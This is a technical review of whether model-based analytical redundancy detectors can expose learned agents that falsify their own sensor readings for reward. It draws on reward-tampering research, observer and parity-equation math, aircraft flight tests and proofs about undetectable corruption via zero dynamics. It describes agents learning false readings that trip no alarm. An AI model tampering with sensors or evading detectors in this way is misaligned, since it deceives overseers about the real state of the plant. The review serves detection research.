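# Detecting learned agents that tamper with their own sensors by analytical redundancy

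## What analytical redundancy is and what sensor tampering is

Analytical redundancy checks a sensor by calculation. Engineers use a mathematical model of the plant and readings from its other instruments to calculate what the sensor should show, then compare the result with its actual reading. This is an alternative to installing a second sensor and comparing the two. Control engineers have used the method since the 1970s, at first on aircraft. Sensor tampering is a more recent concern from AI safety research. A machine-learning agent that earns reward according to what its sensors show can sometimes earn more by corrupting the readings than by doing its job. Engineers designed analytical redundancy to detect broken sensors, and it is much less clear whether it can also detect an agent that falsifies readings for gain.

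### A tank, its sensors and its state

Suppose a pump fills a water tank and a town draws from it. A gauge measures the water level, and meters on the two pipes measure the flow in and out. A controller compares the gauge's reading with the set point, the level the operator wants, and speeds up or slows down the pump. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this cycle in general terms: sensors take measurements, a controller interprets the signals, actuators such as valves and motors carry out its commands, and the sensors then measure how the process has changed.

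The state of a process is the set of quantities that, together with the inputs still to come, determine what it will do next. For the tank, the state is the level. For a weight on a spring, it is the position and velocity, because a weight at a given position may be moving either way. A controller has only sensor readings to act on, not the state itself, so if the gauge sticks at a low value, the pump keeps running until the tank overflows.

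### Two ways to check a gauge

The direct precaution is hardware redundancy, such as fitting three gauges to one tank and taking a vote among their readings. Commercial aircraft rely on it heavily. Hu and Seiler's *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems* gives the usual requirement for flight control electronics as no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The Boeing 777 meets this requirement with three primary flight computing modules, each containing three dissimilar processors, and similar duplication among its sensors and actuators.

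Duplicate sensors add size, weight, power consumption and cost, and small drones cannot carry them. Some systems cannot take another sensor at all. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) gives the example of pressure vessels, whose walls an extra sensor might weaken. Duplicates can also fail together. If three identical floats freeze on the same night, their readings will still agree, so comparing them will not reveal the fault. *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Using Single and Double Transport* (2023) notes that hardware redundancy may miss errors that affect every sensor at once.

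Analytical redundancy checks a sensor against a value calculated from other measurements, rather than against a second sensor of the same kind. Suppose a tank has a base of 2 square metres, and flow meters measure 10 litres a second entering and 6 leaving. The tank should gain 4 litres a second, which raises the level by 2 millimetres a second, or 20 centimetres in 100 seconds. If the level gauge reads 1.00 metres at the start and still reads 1.00 metres after 100 seconds, something is wrong. The gauge may be faulty, a flow meter may have failed, or the tank may leak, and it takes further checks to tell which.

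Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, call an equation of this sort a redundancy relation: a combination of present and past inputs and readings that equals zero as long as nothing has failed. For the tank, write $y(k)$ for the level reading at step $k$, $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ for the two flows, $a$ for the base area and $\Delta t$ for the time between readings. Then

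$$r(k) = y(k) - y(k-1) - \frac{\Delta t}{a}\,\bigl[q_{in}(k-1) - q_{out}(k-1)\bigr]$$

should be zero. Everything after $y(k)$ amounts to what Chow and colleagues call a synthetic measurement, a calculated level to set against the measured one. The general recipe starts from a linear model, $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ and $y(k) = Cx(k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the inputs and $y$ the readings. One then looks for weights that make the unknown state cancel out. In the tank, subtracting one reading from the next does it: the true level drops out and only the flows remain. Chow and colleagues hold that all failure detection rests on relations among measured variables. Two gauges on one tank fit the description as well, since their relation is simply that the difference between them should be zero.

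The residual $r(k)$ is a reading minus the value the model predicted. Noise and modelling errors keep it from being exactly zero, so an engineer sets a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds it. Many detectors get their predictions from an observer, an algorithm that runs the model alongside the plant and keeps correcting it with measurements.

Analytical redundancy saves hardware but makes the system rely on the model and the threshold. Hu and Seiler explain that this makes certification harder because the reliability of the whole system then depends on the detection algorithm as well as the parts. Small error rates also accumulate. If each sample has an independent chance $P_F$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $N$ samples is $1-(1-P_F)^N$. A system that samples 100 times a second takes 360,000 samples an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance per sample gives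 roughly a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm each hour.

More fundamentally, the relation tests only whether the numbers fit one another and the model, not whether they match the actual state of the water. This limitation matters little for broken gauges.

### Reward, and three ways to corrupt it

In reinforcement learning, a learner called an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings a higher total reward, so nobody has to spell out how to do the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

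A computer program called the reward function usually calculates that number from sensor data, and people may revise the program as they see how the agent behaves. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. There are three points at which an agent can make the two differ.

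An agent can alter the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centres through an electrode did something comparable, and forgot to eat and sleep.

An agent can also interfere with the feedback that people use to train or update the reward function. In a hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own, and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues call both this interference and direct alteration of the reward function "reward function tampering".

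The agent can also leave the program and feedback alone and falsify the input. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both see only a few squares near the agent. Visiting certain squares adds a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. With its view full of fake diamonds, the agent collects the highest possible reward in the goal area without having moved a real one. A self-driving car would be in the same position if a faulty GPS receiver placed it at its destination. In a real example from the paper, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it seemed to a human viewer to be holding the object.

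Sensor tampering occurs when an agent falsifies the sensor readings used to judge its conduct. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $S_t$ covers the features of the world that matter to the task and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features show up in the sensor. An agent can change $\Theta^O_t$ legitimately, for example by turning its head, but it is tampering if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designers intended. By this definition, the sensor need not be broken. A camera with a photograph in front of it still records what is in front of it, so an inspection that checks only whether the camera works will miss the tampering.

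The tank has its own version. Put a learned agent in charge of the pump and reward it for every minute in which the gauge shows 1.5 metres. A float that has jammed at that height earns as much as water that stands at it. The flow meters, however, still register what goes in and out, and that is the opening for analytical redundancy. (Measurement tampering is the wider term, for making several measurements of an outcome look good when nobody achieved the outcome. It takes in software tests and written reports as well as physical sensors.)

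### How tampering differs from a fault and from an attack

A fault occurs without anyone intending it. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) traces faults to natural degradation of components or to physical abuse. For a water network, *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) lists leaks, changes in demand, and failures of pumps and sensors. In a sensor attack, an outsider deliberately falsifies readings. According to *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), faults obey the laws of physics and reflect the properties of the equipment, whereas an intelligent adversary injects an attack on purpose, so conventional fault diagnosis needs fundamental changes to handle attacks. In sensor tampering, the controller that the owner put in charge falsifies the readings from inside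 the control loop.

No model of the tank guides the rusting of a gauge, so nothing steers its readings towards the values that the detector expects. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes outside attackers by their prior knowledge of the system's model, what they can read and what they can disrupt, and it finds that knowledge of the model makes attacks harder to detect. An outsider has to acquire this knowledge and access, but a learned agent starts with much of both. It issues the commands, so it has the same inputs that the detector feeds into the detector's model, and it receives at least some of the readings. It has also learned through training how the plant responds, in some designs through an explicit world model, which predicts the next observations from past ones and the agent's actions. It may still have no information about the detector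 or its threshold.

Faults, attacks and tampering differ just as much in motive. Nobody gains from a fault. An attacker wants the plant to do something its owner does not want, and uses false readings to cause that or to hide it. A tampering agent is rewarded for the false reading itself, and the plant may suffer only from neglect. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to tamper is somewhat weaker when the agent shares its camera with the reward function, because covering the lens also blinds the agent. That restraint disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

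Whether an agent conceals its tampering also depends on how alarms affect its reward. If alarms don't reduce its reward, the agent has no reason to avoid them, and its tampering may be as crude as jamming a float. If they do, training favours false readings that set off no alarm. The same detector may therefore face something very like an ordinary fault in one installation and an adaptive adversary, one that adjusts its behaviour to the detector, in another. It matters which one is present, because replacing the gauge repairs a fault but doesn't change a tampering agent.

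### Control theory in AI alignment

Several researchers have argued for bringing control theory into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Perrier (2025) makes the broadest case in *Out of Control* and sees two gaps in existing work. First, much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, so its results are hard to generalise or compare. Second, the field lacks a clear map of where in an AI system each safety measure acts and how the measures affect one another. Perrier wants to fill the first gap with formal control theory's methods for stability, robustness to disturbances and estimation under uncertainty. *Out of Control* proposes an Alignment Control Stack to fill the second. Its ten layers run from physical hardware through system software, training and the model's outputs to interaction among many agents and, at the top, governance.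 Each layer has its own measurable signals and means of control.

A worked example joins two of the layers. Training shifts a model's weights $w$ by chosen updates plus random noise, and a safety score $y = c^{\top}w + v$ measures one weighted sum of the weights, with added noise $v$. A Kalman filter, the standard observer for linear systems with random noise, estimates the weights from the score, and a controller uses the estimate to choose the next update. With more than one weight, the example does not work as written, because the score measures only one combination of them. If training noise moves the weights in every direction, the filter's uncertainty grows without limit and the steady-state gain in Perrier's equations does not exist. The example lacks observability, the property that the readings suffice to reconstruct the state, which a detector of false readings also needs. The example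 also treats the error in the score as random noise rather than deliberate tampering.

Perrier argues that such methods can still be useful for models with billions of parameters and strongly nonlinear behaviour, because stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems and even approximate models can yield useful bounds. Perrier also argues that the risk of gaming a precisely stated objective is common to every optimisation method, and that game-theoretic techniques can allow for it. These are decent reasons to try, but *Out of Control* is a position paper that argues for a research programme without testing it.

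Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argued for treating AI safety as a feedback loop between a system's outputs and people's responses. The main idea they take from control engineering is the safety filter, which monitors an agent's proposed actions and changes those that would lead to harm later on. For example, if a chatbot tells a child to fetch a bowl, the child might put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter should make the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) develops such filters as guardrails for generative AI, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes the transfer of control theory to language-model agents as "recent and accelerating". A safety filter that relies on false observations will judge actions for the wrong situation, whereas analytical redundancy examines the observations themselves.

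### The question and the evidence

Can a comparison between readings and a model expose an agent that falsifies its own readings for reward, and if so, under what conditions?

Several kinds of evidence bear on learned agents that tamper with their own sensors, some more directly than others. Decades of engineering practice provide a record of how well analytical redundancy detects faults, which are unintentional. Mathematical proofs can establish which false readings a check must miss and what an adversary gains by knowing the model, for any plant that satisfies their assumptions. Tests on industrial plants and simulators measure how well detectors catch deliberate falsification, but they usually assume a human attacker. Experiments with learned systems are closer to the case of a learned agent. Recorded incidents come from working installations, where no researcher chose the conditions.

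## How an observer-based detector works, and its record against ordinary faults

For each sensor reading, an observer-based detector predicts the value from a model of the plant and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It feeds part of the difference back into its estimate of the plant's state, and tests whether the difference is too large to be explained by noise. Nearly all of engineers' experience with these detectors is with sensors that stick, drift or break.

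### The model and the observer

The full model of a linear plant adds disturbances, noise and faults to the two equations given earlier:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + E\,d(k) + w(k)$$

$$y(k) = C\,x(k) + f(k) + v(k)$$

As before, $x(k)$ is the state at step $k$, $u(k)$ the known inputs and $y(k)$ the readings. The matrix $A$ determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ how the inputs change the state, and $C$ how the state affects the readings. The disturbance $d(k)$ is an unmeasured influence, such as a leak or a gust of wind, and $E$ determines which parts of the state it affects. Random noise enters the process as $w(k)$ and the sensors as $v(k)$. The sensor fault $f(k)$ is zero while every sensor works.

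In *Fault diagnosis II*, a set of lectures from the University of Bergamo, Mazzoleni explains why disturbances and noise have separate symbols. A designer who knows how a disturbance reaches the readings can cancel its effect completely, but can only reduce the effect of noise.

In the water tank example, now with larger flows, the base is 2 m² and a reading arrives every 10 seconds, so a flow of 1 m³/s would change the level by 5 m per step. The state is the level in metres, the inputs are the inflow and outflow, and the matrices reduce to $A = 1$, $B = (5,\,-5)$ and $C = 1$. With an inflow of 0.10 m³/s and an outflow of 0.06 m³/s, the level rises by 0.20 m per step.

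The observer runs this model alongside the tank:

$$r(k) = y(k) - C\,\hat{x}(k)$$

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\,\hat{x}(k) + B\,u(k) + K\,r(k)$$

Here $\hat{x}(k)$ is the estimate of the state at step $k$, made before that step's reading arrives, $C\hat{x}(k)$ is the predicted reading, and $r(k)$ is the residual. The gain $K$ sets how much of the residual is used to correct the estimate. With a gain of 0, the observer uses only the flow meters. In this tank, a gain of 1 makes each prediction start from the latest reading, and a gain of 0.5 makes it start halfway between the estimate and the reading.

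Without the correction, a wrong starting value would stay in the estimate for good. The estimation error $e(k) = x(k) - \hat{x}(k)$ follows from subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's:

$$e(k+1) = (A - KC)\,e(k) - K f(k) + E\,d(k) + w(k) - K v(k)$$

For the tank, $A - KC$ is 0.5, so any initial error halves at every step. The same equation contains $-Kf(k)$, so a false reading enters the estimate through the correction that removes other errors.

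### A stuck gauge and a shifted gauge

Suppose the level starts at 1.00 m, the gain is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 0.05 m, and noise is negligible. In the first case, the tank fills at 0.20 m per step while the gauge sticks at 1.00 m. In the second, inflow equals outflow, so the level stays at 1.00 m, but the gauge suddenly gains a constant offset of 0.20 m and reads 1.20 m.

| Step | Stuck gauge: prediction (m) | Stuck gauge: residual (m) | Shifted gauge: prediction (m) | Shifted gauge: residual (m) |
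|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.35 | −0.35 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.375 | −0.375 | 1.175 | 0.025 |

With the stuck gauge, each residual is half the previous one, minus 0.20, so the residuals approach −0.40 and the alarm stays on. The flow meters keep registering water that the gauge doesn't show. The alarm is correct, but the estimate is useless because the predictions level off at 1.40 m while the water keeps rising. A controller that used this estimate would overflow the tank.

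With the shifted gauge, the residual halves at each step. It exceeds the threshold for two steps, and the alarm stops after 20 seconds, although the gauge is still wrong by 0.20 m. The residual shrinks because the estimate is moving toward the false reading of 1.20 m.

Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, a textbook from Linköping University, call a fault strongly detectable if a constant fault can leave a lasting residual, and weakly detectable if only changes in it show. Setting $e(k+1) = e(k)$ in the error equation gives the test for an observer with one sensor. The residual settles at

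$$r = \bigl[\,1 - C\,(I - A + KC)^{-1}K\,\bigr]\,f$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the tank this is $1 - 0.5/0.5 = 0$, and any other working gain also gives zero. The reason is physical. A tank with balanced flows can rest at any height, so the shifted readings are just what a working gauge would show on a fuller tank.

Now suppose the outlet drains faster when the tank is fuller, so that any departure from the resting level shrinks by a tenth each step. Then $A$ is 0.9, and the residual settles at a sixth of the offset, or 0.033 m. The fault now shifts the residual permanently, but by less than the threshold. Nyberg and Frisk find the same problem in an aircraft model, where the effect of a constant error in the altitude reading dies away in the residual.

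A second, independent level sensor would expose the shifted gauge. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, for instance, would still read 1.00 m. The difference between the two instruments would stay at 0.20 m for as long as the offset lasted, because the comparison uses no estimate that could absorb the error.

### Parity equations

The redundancy relation that Chow and colleagues used is the simplest case of a parity equation, which checks a window of readings directly and keeps no running estimate. Mazzoleni derives the general form by substituting the state equation into itself. Stack the latest $s+1$ readings into a column $y_s(k)$ and the matching inputs into $u_s(k)$. Then, without faults, noise or disturbances,

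$$y_s(k) = H_o\,x(k-s) + H_u\,u_s(k)$$

The matrix $H_o$ describes how the state at the start of the window shows up in each later reading, and $H_u$ does the same for the inputs. The starting state is the only unknown. If the window is long enough, there are more readings than unknowns, and some row of weights $v_s^{\top}$ satisfies $v_s^{\top}H_o = 0$. The residual is then

$$r(k) = v_s^{\top}\bigl[\,y_s(k) - H_u\,u_s(k)\,\bigr]$$

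In the tank the level carries over unchanged, so $H_o$ is a column of ones and the weights must add up to zero. The weights −1 and 1 reproduce the earlier relation. Its residual is −0.20 at every step for the stuck gauge, but for the shifted gauge it is 0.20 for one step and then zero. A longer window would not stop the residual from returning to zero, because weights that add up to zero cancel a constant offset once every reading in the window has it.

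An observer with a gain of 1 would produce these same residuals. This is an instance of a general result: a parity equation is equivalent to a deadbeat observer, one whose error vanishes after a fixed number of steps. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2025) give this result in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey from Delft University of Technology. They recommend designing the detector as a parity equation, which takes only linear algebra, and running it as an observer, which needs only the latest estimate and reading.

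### How large is too large?

The threshold of 0.05 m was convenient arithmetic. On a real tank the noise decides it. The chi-squared test combines the residuals of all the sensors into one number,

$$g(k) = r(k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(k)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in healthy operation. It weights each residual by how much it normally varies and allows for residuals that vary together. If the noise is Gaussian, $g(k)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals, and a standard table gives the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per reading requires a limit of 6.63 for one residual and 9.21 for two.

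If the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 0.02 m, a threshold of 0.05 m corresponds to $g = 6.25$. A healthy gauge's residual will exceed this threshold about 1.2 percent of the time, which at 360 readings an hour means four or five false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.08 m cuts that to about one in 44 hours, but the detector then misses some errors it would have caught at 0.05 m.

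The chi-squared test judges each reading alone, so it can miss a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the evidence up. Nyberg and Frisk give it in this form:

$$T(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; T(k-1) + |r(k)| - \nu\bigr)$$

The allowance $\nu$ is about the size of the residual when nothing is wrong, so the sum keeps falling back to zero until a persistent fault makes it climb past its own threshold.

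If the tank's gauge drifts upwards by 2 cm a step, the residual approaches 0.04 m and never reaches 0.05 m, so a plain threshold raises no alarm while the gauge's error grows without limit. A CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.02 m and a threshold of 0.10 m raises an alarm at the seventh step, when the gauge reads 14 cm too high. On the shifted gauge, the same test keeps the alarm on for 14 steps, compared with two for the plain threshold, but it also clears eventually because the residual it adds up has died away.

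### Finding the sensor that failed

An alarm shows that the readings and the model disagree. To find the culprit, engineers run several observers, each using a different selection of sensors. An observer that never uses a given gauge cannot respond when that gauge fails. Give the tank two level gauges, one observer for each, and a direct comparison between them:

| What has failed | Observer using gauge 1 | Observer using gauge 2 | Gauge 1 minus gauge 2 |
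|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 | responds | silent | responds |
| Gauge 2 | silent | responds | responds |
| A flow meter, or the tank leaks | responds | responds | silent |

Each row has its own pattern, which identifies the fault, except that a leak and a bad flow meter still look alike. The pattern can also change over time. If gauge 1 has gained a constant offset, its observer soon stops signalling a fault. The two gauges still disagree, but the pattern no longer shows which one is wrong.

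Isolation also requires more sensors. According to Sheikhi and colleagues, a plant needs at least as many sensors as faults to give each fault its own filter and so tell simultaneous faults apart. Nyberg and Frisk show that the number of independent residuals equals the number of sensors minus the number of unknown disturbances to cancel. A tank with one gauge and no meter on its outlet has one sensor and one unknown disturbance, the town's demand, so it has no residual that is free of that demand.

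### The F-8 flights

Aircraft designers had a strong reason to want this kind of isolation. Stengel explains in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* that two identical channels can reveal a failure but not which channel has failed, whereas a system with three can keep working by using the middle value. If calculation could identify which of two sensors had failed, an aircraft could do without the third.

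NASA tried this on the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a fighter converted for research on computerised flight control. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory began the study in 1975. *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW* covers the early stage, in which engineers used a real-time simulator and injected failures into data recorded on a flight. The method then ran on 13 flights between September 1979 and July 1981, totalling about nine hours. Deckert (1983) describes these flights in detail in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital*.

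The F-8 system detected a fault by comparing two sensors of the same type, and used analytical redundancy only to decide which of the two had failed. For a rate gyro, which measures how fast the aircraft is turning, it compared the accumulated turn with the change in attitude measured by another instrument. For an accelerometer, it compared accumulated acceleration with the change in airspeed, or the measured force with the force predicted by an aerodynamic model. A sequential test, closely related to the CUSUM, added up the evidence sample by sample until the total reached a limit set for a 1-in-10,000 chance of error.

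The crew injected failures through software while the aircraft flew. In near-level flight, with a constant error one and a half times the size that the designers had defined as a failure, the system needed these average times to name the bad sensor:

| Sensor | Injected error | Time to isolate (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | 0.3 |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.053 rad | 0.54 |
| Pitch rate gyro | 0.053 rad/s | 0.9 |
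| Normal accelerometer | 0.3 g | 6.51 |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 0.3 g | 7.26 |

The two slow cases rely on airspeed. Gusts also change airspeed, so the test included an allowance for wind shear, and the evidence of an accelerometer fault took longer to exceed it.

Two real failures also occurred. One of the two angle-of-attack vanes developed an electrical break, and the new system flagged the vane as failed 24 seconds before the aircraft's existing software detected a disagreement. On another flight, one of the three computers failed, and every signal it supplied jumped to its extreme value. The system flagged all of them as failed within 1.3 seconds.

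The most instructive result was that the system had difficulty isolating one kind of error in the normal accelerometer during tight turns. After long analysis, the engineers traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both meters drew air through the same pressure openings and were wrong by the same amount, so comparing them did not reveal the error, which then spoiled the calculation used to check the accelerometer. When the engineers removed the presumed error from the recorded data, isolation worked well.

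Deckert cautioned that nine hours of flight are too few to estimate rates of false or missed alarms, and far too few to compare with a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The system ran in parallel with the existing software and never chose which sensors were used to fly the aircraft. Tuning it took "painstaking and tedious" analysis of flight recordings, which Deckert considered impractical to repeat for each aircraft in a fleet. The F-8 flights are good evidence that calculation can identify which of two disagreeing sensors is faulty within seconds, but weaker evidence for relying on calculation alone, because the system detected faults by comparing duplicate sensors.

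### Model error and false alarms

Much of the tuning on the F-8 went into handling errors in the model. Deckert concluded that it mattered more to determine whether a slow change in a residual came from a failed sensor or from the model than to use the best statistical test. For each check, the system therefore estimated the largest residual that a healthy sensor and an imperfect model could produce, and counted only the excess as evidence of failure. In trials with a 10 percent error in the assumed lift, it never identified the wrong vane as failed, though at high angles of attack it sometimes reached no decision.

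The tank example shows why making a detector more sensitive can also cause false alarms. If the inflow meter reads 1 percent high, the model adds 5 mm too much at every step, and with a gain of 0.5 the residual settles at 10 mm, below the threshold. Cutting the gain to 0.05 would make the observer follow the gauge more slowly, so the alarm for the shifted gauge would last 28 steps instead of two. But the residual from the same 1 percent error would then grow to 100 mm, twice the threshold, and set off the alarm even though every level gauge was working correctly.

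Sheikhi and colleagues describe this as the trade-off between the false-alarm rate and the missed-alarm rate. Stengel warns that false alarms, which engineers call nuisance trips, take working equipment out of use and cut missions short. Model error is also a bigger problem in fault detection than in ordinary control. A controller keeps correcting the plant, so a rough model may be good enough, whereas a detector treats any discrepancy as a possible fault.

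Engineers have several ways to ease this trade-off. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, treats robustness to model error as a precondition for the method and develops unknown input observers, whose estimation error does not depend on chosen disturbances. Chen also approximates some model errors as disturbances so that the same observers can cancel them, and applies this approach to the sensors of a jet engine. Each cancelled disturbance removes some redundancy, as in the earlier example of the tank without an outlet meter.

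Model error often grows with activity in the plant, so another remedy, described by Nyberg and Frisk, is to raise and lower the threshold with the inputs. For the tank, a limit of 0.05 m plus 0.1 m for every m³/s of inflow would cover the 1 percent meter error at any pumping rate. If the assumed bound on the model error is correct, that error cannot cause a false alarm. However, the threshold is higher when the pump is running hard, so larger faults can go undetected then, and Nyberg and Frisk insist that such techniques never replace a better model.

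Sheikhi and colleagues favour designing the filter from recorded data. Their method splits the residual into a part due to faults and a part due to mismatch between the model and the real plant. It then searches for the filter that makes the mismatch part as small as possible on fault-free data, while keeping a minimum response to faults and still cancelling the unknown state. The search becomes a series of quadratic programs, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves well even for large systems. The designer can minimise either the average mismatch over several recordings or the worst. The method depends on the recordings being representative and free of faults. If a gauge was already wrong when the engineers collected the data, its error becomes part of the filter's baseline for normal behaviour.

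In active diagnosis, the designer also adds test inputs to the plant to make faults easier to detect. For example, changing the level exposes a gauge that reads 10 percent high at every level. Test inputs would not help detect a constant offset, however, because in a linear system with an exact model, an additive error contributes the same amount to the residual whatever the inputs are.

### Detectors in service today

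Duplicate hardware is still the standard way to diagnose guidance and control faults in aircraft, and it fits existing certification rules, according to a workshop report from IEEE CSS (2019), a professional society for control engineers.

Airbus is an exception. A failure in the electronics that move a control surface can make the surface oscillate, which puts heavy loads on the airframe. The A380's flight control computer detects these oscillations by analytical redundancy, using a model of the hydraulic actuator. In validation it detected the full range of oscillations it was designed for, without false alarms. A newer model-based monitor, which Airbus developed with the University of Bordeaux, is certified for the A350 and has been in passenger service since January 2015. A certified function on an airliner is stronger evidence than a research flight, but this monitor covers one well-understood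 type of failure, and Airbus has kept its duplicate hardware.

Cars use the method more widely. Many production engines have sensors for air flow, manifold pressure and engine speed. The engine computer looks up the air flow expected at the measured pressure and speed, and compares it with the measured flow. A large difference means a sensor has failed or air is leaking between the sensors. Nyberg and Frisk report that diagnosis of all kinds can take up more than half of the software in an engine's control computer.

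The newest methods are mostly experimental. Sheikhi and colleagues describe trials on an automated Renault Grand Scenic, where a filter estimated two overlapping steering faults within 0.15 seconds, as well as work on chip-making machines and an industrial printer. Design methods are now fairly complete for linear systems with good models. For nonlinear plants, exact methods soon become too complex, so designers often use linear filters made robust to the mismatch between the linear model and the plant.

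### What the record assumes about faults

This whole record depends on the assumption that a fault does not respond to the detector, which is so natural in engineering that few authors state it. To calculate a missed-alarm rate, an engineer fixes a distribution for the faulty readings, such as a shift of 0.2 g plus noise, and then chooses a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many faults the detector catches but does not change the faults themselves. Deckert's allowance for model error depends on the same assumption. A failing gyro's error may stay within the allowance for a while, but nothing keeps it there, and further wear or the next manoeuvre will probably push it out. Under this assumption, injected failures are a fair test, because the next vane will break in the same way whether or not the software caught the last one.

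Sheikhi and colleagues define a fault broadly enough to include stealthy manipulation. They mention an alternative view in which the filter and an attacker are opponents in a game, but leave it outside their survey. If false readings depend on whether the alarm sounds, a missed-alarm rate measured on stuck gauges and broken vanes no longer predicts how often the detector will miss those readings.

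## Proofs about which false readings leave no trace

Proofs can cover every false reading that a plant's equations allow, whatever produced it, while missed-alarm rates measured on broken sensors cannot. They show that some false readings exactly match what correctly working sensors could report during a real run of the plant, so no detector can catch them. Whether such readings exist depends largely on which sensors still report correctly.

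### Two explanations for one record

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo consider an adversary that knows the plant's equations and its full state at all times, and can alter both the readings and the plant. Tampering is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, from some starting state.

A detector sounds an alarm or stays silent based on the readings, the known inputs and the model. If an honest run and a corrupted run supply identical data, the detector must respond to both in the same way, so it either misses the corruption or also sounds a false alarm on the honest run. More computing power or a neural network in place of the observer would not help, because the data would still be identical.

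The shifted gauge on the balanced tank set off a brief alarm only because the 20 cm offset appeared partway through. If the gauge had read 20 cm too high from the first reading, the error would have been undetectable. An undetectable corruption has to fit the plant's behaviour at every step, including the step at which it begins.

### Zero dynamics

For linear plants, Pasqualetti and colleagues turn this idea into a test on the matrices. Let $a(k)$ be the adversary's signal at step $k$, $B_a$ its effect on the plant and $D_a$ its effect on the readings. Suppose a corrupted run and an honest run have the same known inputs and give the same readings, and let $z(k)$ be the difference between their states. Subtracting one run's equations from the other's leaves

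$$z(k+1) = A\,z(k) + B_a\,a(k)$$

$$0 = C\,z(k) + D_a\,a(k)$$

The difference $z$ moves according to the plant's own equations but never shows in the readings. Engineers call such hidden motion the zero dynamics of the system, and the theorem states that a corruption is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics. Hidden motion of this kind exists if and only if some number $\lambda$, some nonzero $z$ and some $g$ satisfy

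$$(\lambda I - A)\,z = B_a\,g, \qquad C z + D_a\,g = 0$$

The number $\lambda$, called an invariant zero, is the factor by which the hidden motion grows or shrinks at each step. For the balanced tank with a false gauge, $\lambda$ is 1, so the hidden difference stays constant, as the 20 cm offset did. For the tank that drains faster when it is fuller, $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the hidden difference shrinks at each step. A constant offset left a lasting residual in that tank because the extra water would have drained away.

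If the adversary falsifies sensors but leaves the plant alone, $B_a$ is zero. The hidden motion must then leave every honest sensor's reading unchanged, which is possible only if the honest sensors together cannot determine the state. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) expresses this as a guarantee that a detector can notice any $q$ false sensors if and only if the others still determine the state, whichever $q$ are false. The paper describes this property as a kind of analytical redundancy.

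In a standard test model of a power grid with 14 junctions, or buses, a check that compares only measurements taken at the same instant can miss a falsification of as few as four of them. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a detector that also uses the grid's dynamics misses no falsification, even if every measurement but one is false. That measurement is the angle of one generator's rotor, which they assume the operator has protected. The operator can work out the grid's whole state by tracking that angle over time, and so can also calculate how far off each of the other measurements is.

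Injecting a secret test signal works against an adversary that only replays old recordings. However, test inputs could not expose the tank's constant offset, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that they cannot expose any undetectable corruption of a linear plant, because the signal changes the uncorrupted and corrupted records equally. Random noise also affects both records equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and it lets an adversary make additional falsifications that look like noise.

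### What the plant's connections decide

Engineers often know which quantities in a plant affect which others before they know how strongly. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore draw the plant as a graph, with a point for each adversary input, state variable and reading, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. They first assume that the detector knows the plant's starting state. In that case, undetectable corruption is impossible for almost all numerical values of these effects if the graph has a path from each adversary input to a reading, with no two paths sharing a point. Otherwise it is possible whatever the values, so retuning the plant will not remove the weakness.

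Influences can cancel if they affect the sensors only through the same quantity. An unmetered inflow and an unmetered outflow both affect the tank's gauge only through the water level, so equal flows leave no trace in its reading. A meter on either pipe would measure one of the flows separately.

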